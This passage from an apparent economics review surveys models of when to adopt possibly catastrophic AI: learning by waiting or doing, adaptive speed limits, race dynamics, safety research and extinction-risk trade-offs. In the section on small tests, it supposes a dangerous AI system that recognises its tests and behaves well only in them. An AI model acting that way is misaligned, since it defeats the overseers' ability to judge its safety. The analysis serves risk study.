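The footnote is harder to reconcile with the model. In the model, people learn about the technology only by using it, so a society that waits until it knows more will wait forever. Anyone who wants to apply the model to AI has to either drop learning more as a reason to wait or add another way to learn.

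### Learning by waiting and learning by doing

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, assume that society learns about the risks over time. They find that the best adoption path is gradual and typically convex, meaning slow at first and faster later. If the damage would be large and proportional to the technology's productivity, faster growth in that productivity is a reason to adopt it more slowly.

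Learning by waiting would change Pitsuwan's results a good deal. Suppose that, if the state is bad, research has a 0.2 probability of exposing the danger in each period without use. A society that started with a 0.40 belief that the state is bad and found nothing would be at 0.348 after one period and 0.299 after two, which is below the myopic threshold. In Pitsuwan's model, the same society stays at 0.40 and never starts using the technology. With research, too much caution would delay use instead of preventing it permanently.

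In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, Gans (2024) questions the assumption that time alone brings knowledge. Gans calls learning of this kind "lab learning" and compares it with learning by doing, in which a harm is discovered only when people adopt the technology. In the model, a regulator chooses how widely to allow AI in each of two periods. If AI is harmful, the chance of discovering the harm in the first period equals the rate of adoption, so full adoption reveals whether AI is harmful. The updating rule is the same as Pitsuwan's, with the rate of adoption in place of λ.

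Suppose one period of full adoption brings a gain of 0.1, a harmful AI does damage of 0.3, and δ is 0.8. A regulator who expected to learn nothing would allow AI if they put the probability that it is harmful at 0.333 or less. If using AI reveals whether it is harmful and the regulator can then reverse adoption, the first period also has value as a test, and the threshold rises to 0.474.

The table shows how learning affects first-period adoption. Optimists are regulators who would allow AI based on their current beliefs, and pessimists are those who would not.

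| | Adoption is reversible | Adoption is irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| **Learning by doing** | Faster | Slower for optimists, faster for some pessimists |
| **Learning by waiting** | No change | Slower for optimists, no change for pessimists |

With the same numbers and irreversible adoption, a regulator with a belief of 0.25 would allow AI at about 81% of full scale instead of 100%, and one with a belief of 0.35 would allow it at about 46% instead of not at all. Gans (2025), the version in *Economic Policy*, keeps the general conclusion that learning by doing favours faster adoption, especially if adoption is reversible.

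This is a good argument about the harms Gans mostly has in mind, such as lost jobs, misinformation and weaker cybersecurity, but it doesn't carry over to a permanent catastrophe. In Gans's model, "irreversible" describes the adoption of AI, whereas people in Pitsuwan's model can always stop using the technology but may be unable to undo the damage. Gans also points out that laboratory tests can reveal a system's direct effects, but not how students, for example, will change their behaviour once everyone has the system.

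### A speed limit that changes with the evidence

In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) model a firm that decides at each date how far to scale up a technology and cannot scale back. Information arrives both as the scale grows and as time passes, and the firm may learn more than the regulator does. The firm also gives too little weight to the harm to others, or keeps too much of the gain.

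The regulator works out the path it would choose if it ran the technology itself with only its own information, then uses that path as a ceiling. At each date the firm may go up to the ceiling without paying anything. Koh and Sanguanmoo call this speed limit adaptive because the next ceiling depends on what the regulator has learned by then.

If the firm knows no more than the regulator, it will at worst go up to the ceiling, which is the path the regulator would have chosen. If the firm knows more, it may stop short. A firm that worries less about harm than society does will hold back only when its information is unfavorable or when it expects to learn something worth waiting for, so society is at least as well off with the slower path. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no other rule gives a better worst-case guarantee. If the technology has a finite number of levels, this is also the only rule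 that both gives this guarantee and never gives the regulator reason to replace it partway through.

A ceiling can't make a firm go faster than it wants to, so in Pitsuwan's terms it remedies only over-testing. The proof also concerns a single firm, and a race between several would be a different problem.

People could keep using existing AI models while the next one is held back, so a society could learn by waiting and by doing at the same time.

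### Small tests and near misses

In Pitsuwan's main model, a technology is used either fully or not at all, but a developer can try an AI system on a few people, or in an isolated computer network, before releasing it to everyone. Such small tests are a real improvement only if they reduce the possible harm by more than they reduce the information. In the paper's appendix, risk and information shrink together, and use at 20% of full scale brings 20% of the benefit and 20% of the chance of a catastrophe. With a fragility of 0.3, five periods of such use would cause a catastrophe in 26.6% of bad worlds, compared with 30% for one period at full scale, and would teach people slightly less.

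Pitsuwan's model leaves out near misses, harms that people can recover from, which could also teach them about the risk. Suppose that an incident is twice as likely if the technology is dangerous. A single incident would then raise the belief that it is dangerous from 0.25 to 0.40, and generations that followed the myopic threshold would stop without having suffered a catastrophe. It is much less clear how much a real incident should change anyone's belief, since a minor accident with an AI system may be weak evidence about global catastrophe. The model also assumes that everyone learns new information at once, but the company involved in an incident may know more than the public.

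Small tests are also less informative if a dangerous system can recognise them. An uneventful test is evidence of safety only to the extent that a dangerous system would probably have caused trouble in it. Suppose that a dangerous AI system recognises half of its tests and behaves well in those. The chance that a test exposes it falls from 0.3 to 0.15, so an uneventful test lowers the belief that the system is dangerous from 0.25 to 0.221 rather than to 0.189. If it recognised every test, the belief would stay at 0.25 however many it passed.

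The generations in Pitsuwan's model learn by exposing themselves to the real danger. A developer who runs small tests instead of using the technology learns more safely, but finding no harm may then be weaker evidence that the technology is safe. Even real use can mislead if the harm is slow. Koh and Sanguanmoo allow for side effects that become visible only after enough time has passed, however widely people use the technology.

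### Would a disaster stop anyone?

After a catastrophe, everyone in Pitsuwan's model stops using the technology, and the patient planner relies on this. If people kept using it anyway, testing would have no value as information, and the planner's threshold at δ = 0.95 would fall from 0.573 to 0.167.

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that they might not. The paper describes a race between two players, such as the United States and China, to deploy artificial general intelligence, AI that can perform all human cognitive tasks. The leader pays a cost I. With probability q the AI is safe and the leader wins a prize V. Otherwise, it causes a catastrophe that costs each player D. In the simplest version the follower gets no share of the prize, so the expected payoffs are

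Leading: qV − (1 − q)D − I

Following: −(1 − q)D

The expected loss from a catastrophe is the same in both lines, so it cancels when a player compares them. Leading is better whenever qV is larger than I, no matter how bad the catastrophe would be.

Suppose I = 1, q = 0.8 and D = 10. Each player would rather lead than follow once the prize exceeds 1.25. But leading has a positive expected payoff only if the prize exceeds 3.75, and the two players' combined expected payoff is positive only above 6.25. Tan calls the range from 1.25 to 3.75 the "suicide region". Doubling D raises the upper end of that range to 6.25 and doesn't change the lower end.

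Tan concludes that a "warning shot", a disaster short of human extinction, would not stop the race by itself, because it would lead the players to expect a larger D, and D does not affect who wants to go first. A warning shot could speed up the race if each player thinks its own AI is safer than its rival's. With the numbers above, a player who puts its own chance of success at 0.8 and its rival's at 0.7 would want to go first however small the prize.

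This conclusion is too strong, because a disaster would presumably also lower the players' estimate of q, which affects their decision. If their estimate fell from 0.8 to 0.4, the prize needed to make leading attractive would double to 2.5. The race would slow a little, but the players would still go ahead at prizes far below the 17.5 that would give the leader a positive expected payoff.

The cancellation also depends on Tan's assumption that if one player waits, the rival will deploy an equally dangerous AI. If waiting could persuade the rival to wait too, D would affect the decision again. Tan discusses a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which mutual restraint is stable if the harm from misaligned AI (AI with goals that its developers did not intend) exceeds the advantage of going first. Tan replies that this model describes the choice before a race begins. So the disagreement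 is largely about whether a rival would go ahead regardless.

A change in the payoffs would stop Tan's race. If the follower received 40% of the prize in the example, neither player would want to lead until the prize reached 6.25, the point at which the two together would gain. Tan also proposes that the leader post a deposit and forfeit it for deploying an AI without independent safety certification. The deposit would have to be 2D to match the planner's threshold, which Tan concedes nobody could pay if D were the cost of global ruin.

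Pitsuwan's preemption depends on the warning that an early catastrophe would give, so it disappears if disasters don't stop anyone. Tan's symmetric race has a similar preemption, but there the leader hurries because the follower gets nothing, while Pitsuwan's generations have no prize to lose. Going first doesn't change the risk in Tan's race, so its preemption remains even if disasters don't stop anyone.

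### Companies instead of generations

AI developers are contemporaries who release models months apart. If we treat each release as a generation in Pitsuwan's model, a period lasts three months instead of 30 years. Dividing both s and λ by 120 to match leaves the myopic threshold at 0.333, but the equilibrium thresholds then range only from 0.333 to 0.334, whatever the discount factor. One release changes beliefs too little, and the next poses too small a threat, to affect the decision. Caution and preemption are substantial only when periods are long and each carries a large risk.

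Nobody in Pitsuwan's model decides more than once, so a company that expects to make dozens of releases would look further ahead than the model assumes. The firms in Keller and Rady's *Breakdowns* decide repeatedly and learn from their rivals, but each is harmed only by its own breakdowns. In Tan's model, a catastrophe harms all the players, but they learn nothing from each other's use of AI. A model of AI companies would need to include both learning from rivals and shared harm from a catastrophe.

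The assumption that only the young gain is also doubtful for AI, which may help develop medicines for old people. If the old gained 0.05 from each use in the running example, they would support use at beliefs up to 0.167 instead of opposing it at any belief above zero. They would then no longer always vote to abstain. A planner who considered only the present period would also support use at beliefs up to 0.25 instead of 0.167.

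### Safety research and rising capability

Fragility is constant in Pitsuwan's model, but safety research may lower it and more capable AI models may raise it. If research lowers it, society has a reason to wait even if it learns nothing about whether the technology is dangerous. Suppose fragility, λ, starts at 0.3 and research halves it every period. If people use the technology from the start, a catastrophe eventually occurs in about 49% of bad worlds. If they first wait for two periods of research, it occurs in about 14%.

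Here λ has to keep falling. If research reduced it once, from 0.3 to 0.15, and then stopped, a catastrophe would still be practically certain in the bad state, but it would come later. Koh and Sanguanmoo mention another possibility, in which safety work makes a dangerous technology safe, but more slowly if people have already scaled it up.

Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models a laboratory that divides its computing power among customers, capability research and safety research. Safety knowledge reduces the danger from every later model. A catastrophe can come from operating the current model or from advancing to a stronger one, and a pause removes only the second danger. The safe option in Pitsuwan's footnote would therefore not be entirely safe, since the existing models would still be in use.

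Gan asks whether a regulator can promise both to keep the monthly risk of catastrophe below a ceiling of about 1% and to delay development by at most 12 months. In the main scenario, development takes 18 months at full speed, so the deadline allows 30 months in total. Without protection, the final model's risk would be about 57 times the ceiling, and safety research would have to halve it nearly six times. Each halving takes 2.9 months even if all computing power goes to safety, so reaching the ceiling takes at least 17 months.

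One way to keep both promises is to do only safety research first and then repeat the full-speed path of development. This is feasible because computing power quadruples in a year. A laboratory that starts a year late needs only an eighth of its computing power, instead of half, to match the original pace of capability research, which leaves more for other work. If safety research is just productive enough for this plan to keep both promises, putting all the spare computing power into safety leaves an 8% chance of catastrophe, compared with 75% at full speed. Customers lose 13% of the value of five years of service.

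These figures give a sense of scale, but they rest on judgments by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan stresses that nobody has measured how productive safety research is. Gan cites an argument by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, that slower progress in capability could allow an extra year or two for safety work. In the main scenario, devoting all computing power to safety for a year would reduce the danger by about 94%, and doing so for six weeks would reduce it by about 28%.

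### Extinction risk and very large benefits

In Pitsuwan's model, the benefit of using the technology for one period is always less than the harm of a catastrophe. Some people expect AI to bring far larger benefits. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, ask how much risk of extinction a planner would accept for enormously faster growth. In their model, consumption grows by 1.75% a year if AI does not take over the main economic and political decisions. If it does, consumption grows by 30% a year forever, unless the AI turns out to be misaligned and humanity dies out at once.

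The answer depends mainly on risk aversion, which in this model measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. The table gives the highest risk the planner would accept when discounting the future at 3% a year.

| Risk aversion | Highest acceptable risk of immediate extinction |
|---|---|
| 0.7 | Any risk short of certainty |
| 1 | 45% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% |
| 2 | About 0.001% |

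If the parameter for how quickly extra consumption loses value is 1 or below, wellbeing can rise without limit as consumption grows. At 0.7, it rises so fast that the discounted total is infinite, and any chance of reaching it outweighs everything else. Above 1, wellbeing has a ceiling, so even unlimited consumption adds only a finite amount. Growiec and Prettner regard 1.5 as realistic. At that value, the planner would accept certain extinction in exchange for faster growth only if extinction came at least 196 years after the takeover.

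The very low figures also depend on how well off people already are. Growiec and Prettner measure consumption as a multiple of a subsistence minimum, at which wellbeing is zero. Setting today's consumption at about 47,000 times that minimum reproduces all the finite figures in the table. That multiple looks like a yearly amount in dollars compared with a minimum of one dollar. At a risk aversion of 1.5, people at that level already have 99.5% of the greatest possible wellbeing, so they have almost nothing to gain from AI. If today's consumption were 50 times the minimum instead, the acceptable risk would rise from 0.28% to 8.8%.

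Growiec and Prettner expect that a few political leaders or heads of AI companies will probably make the actual decision, and suspect that these people have an unusually low aversion to existential risk. According to the table, someone with a risk aversion of 1 would readily accept a 1% chance of extinction, while a planner at 1.5 would refuse it.
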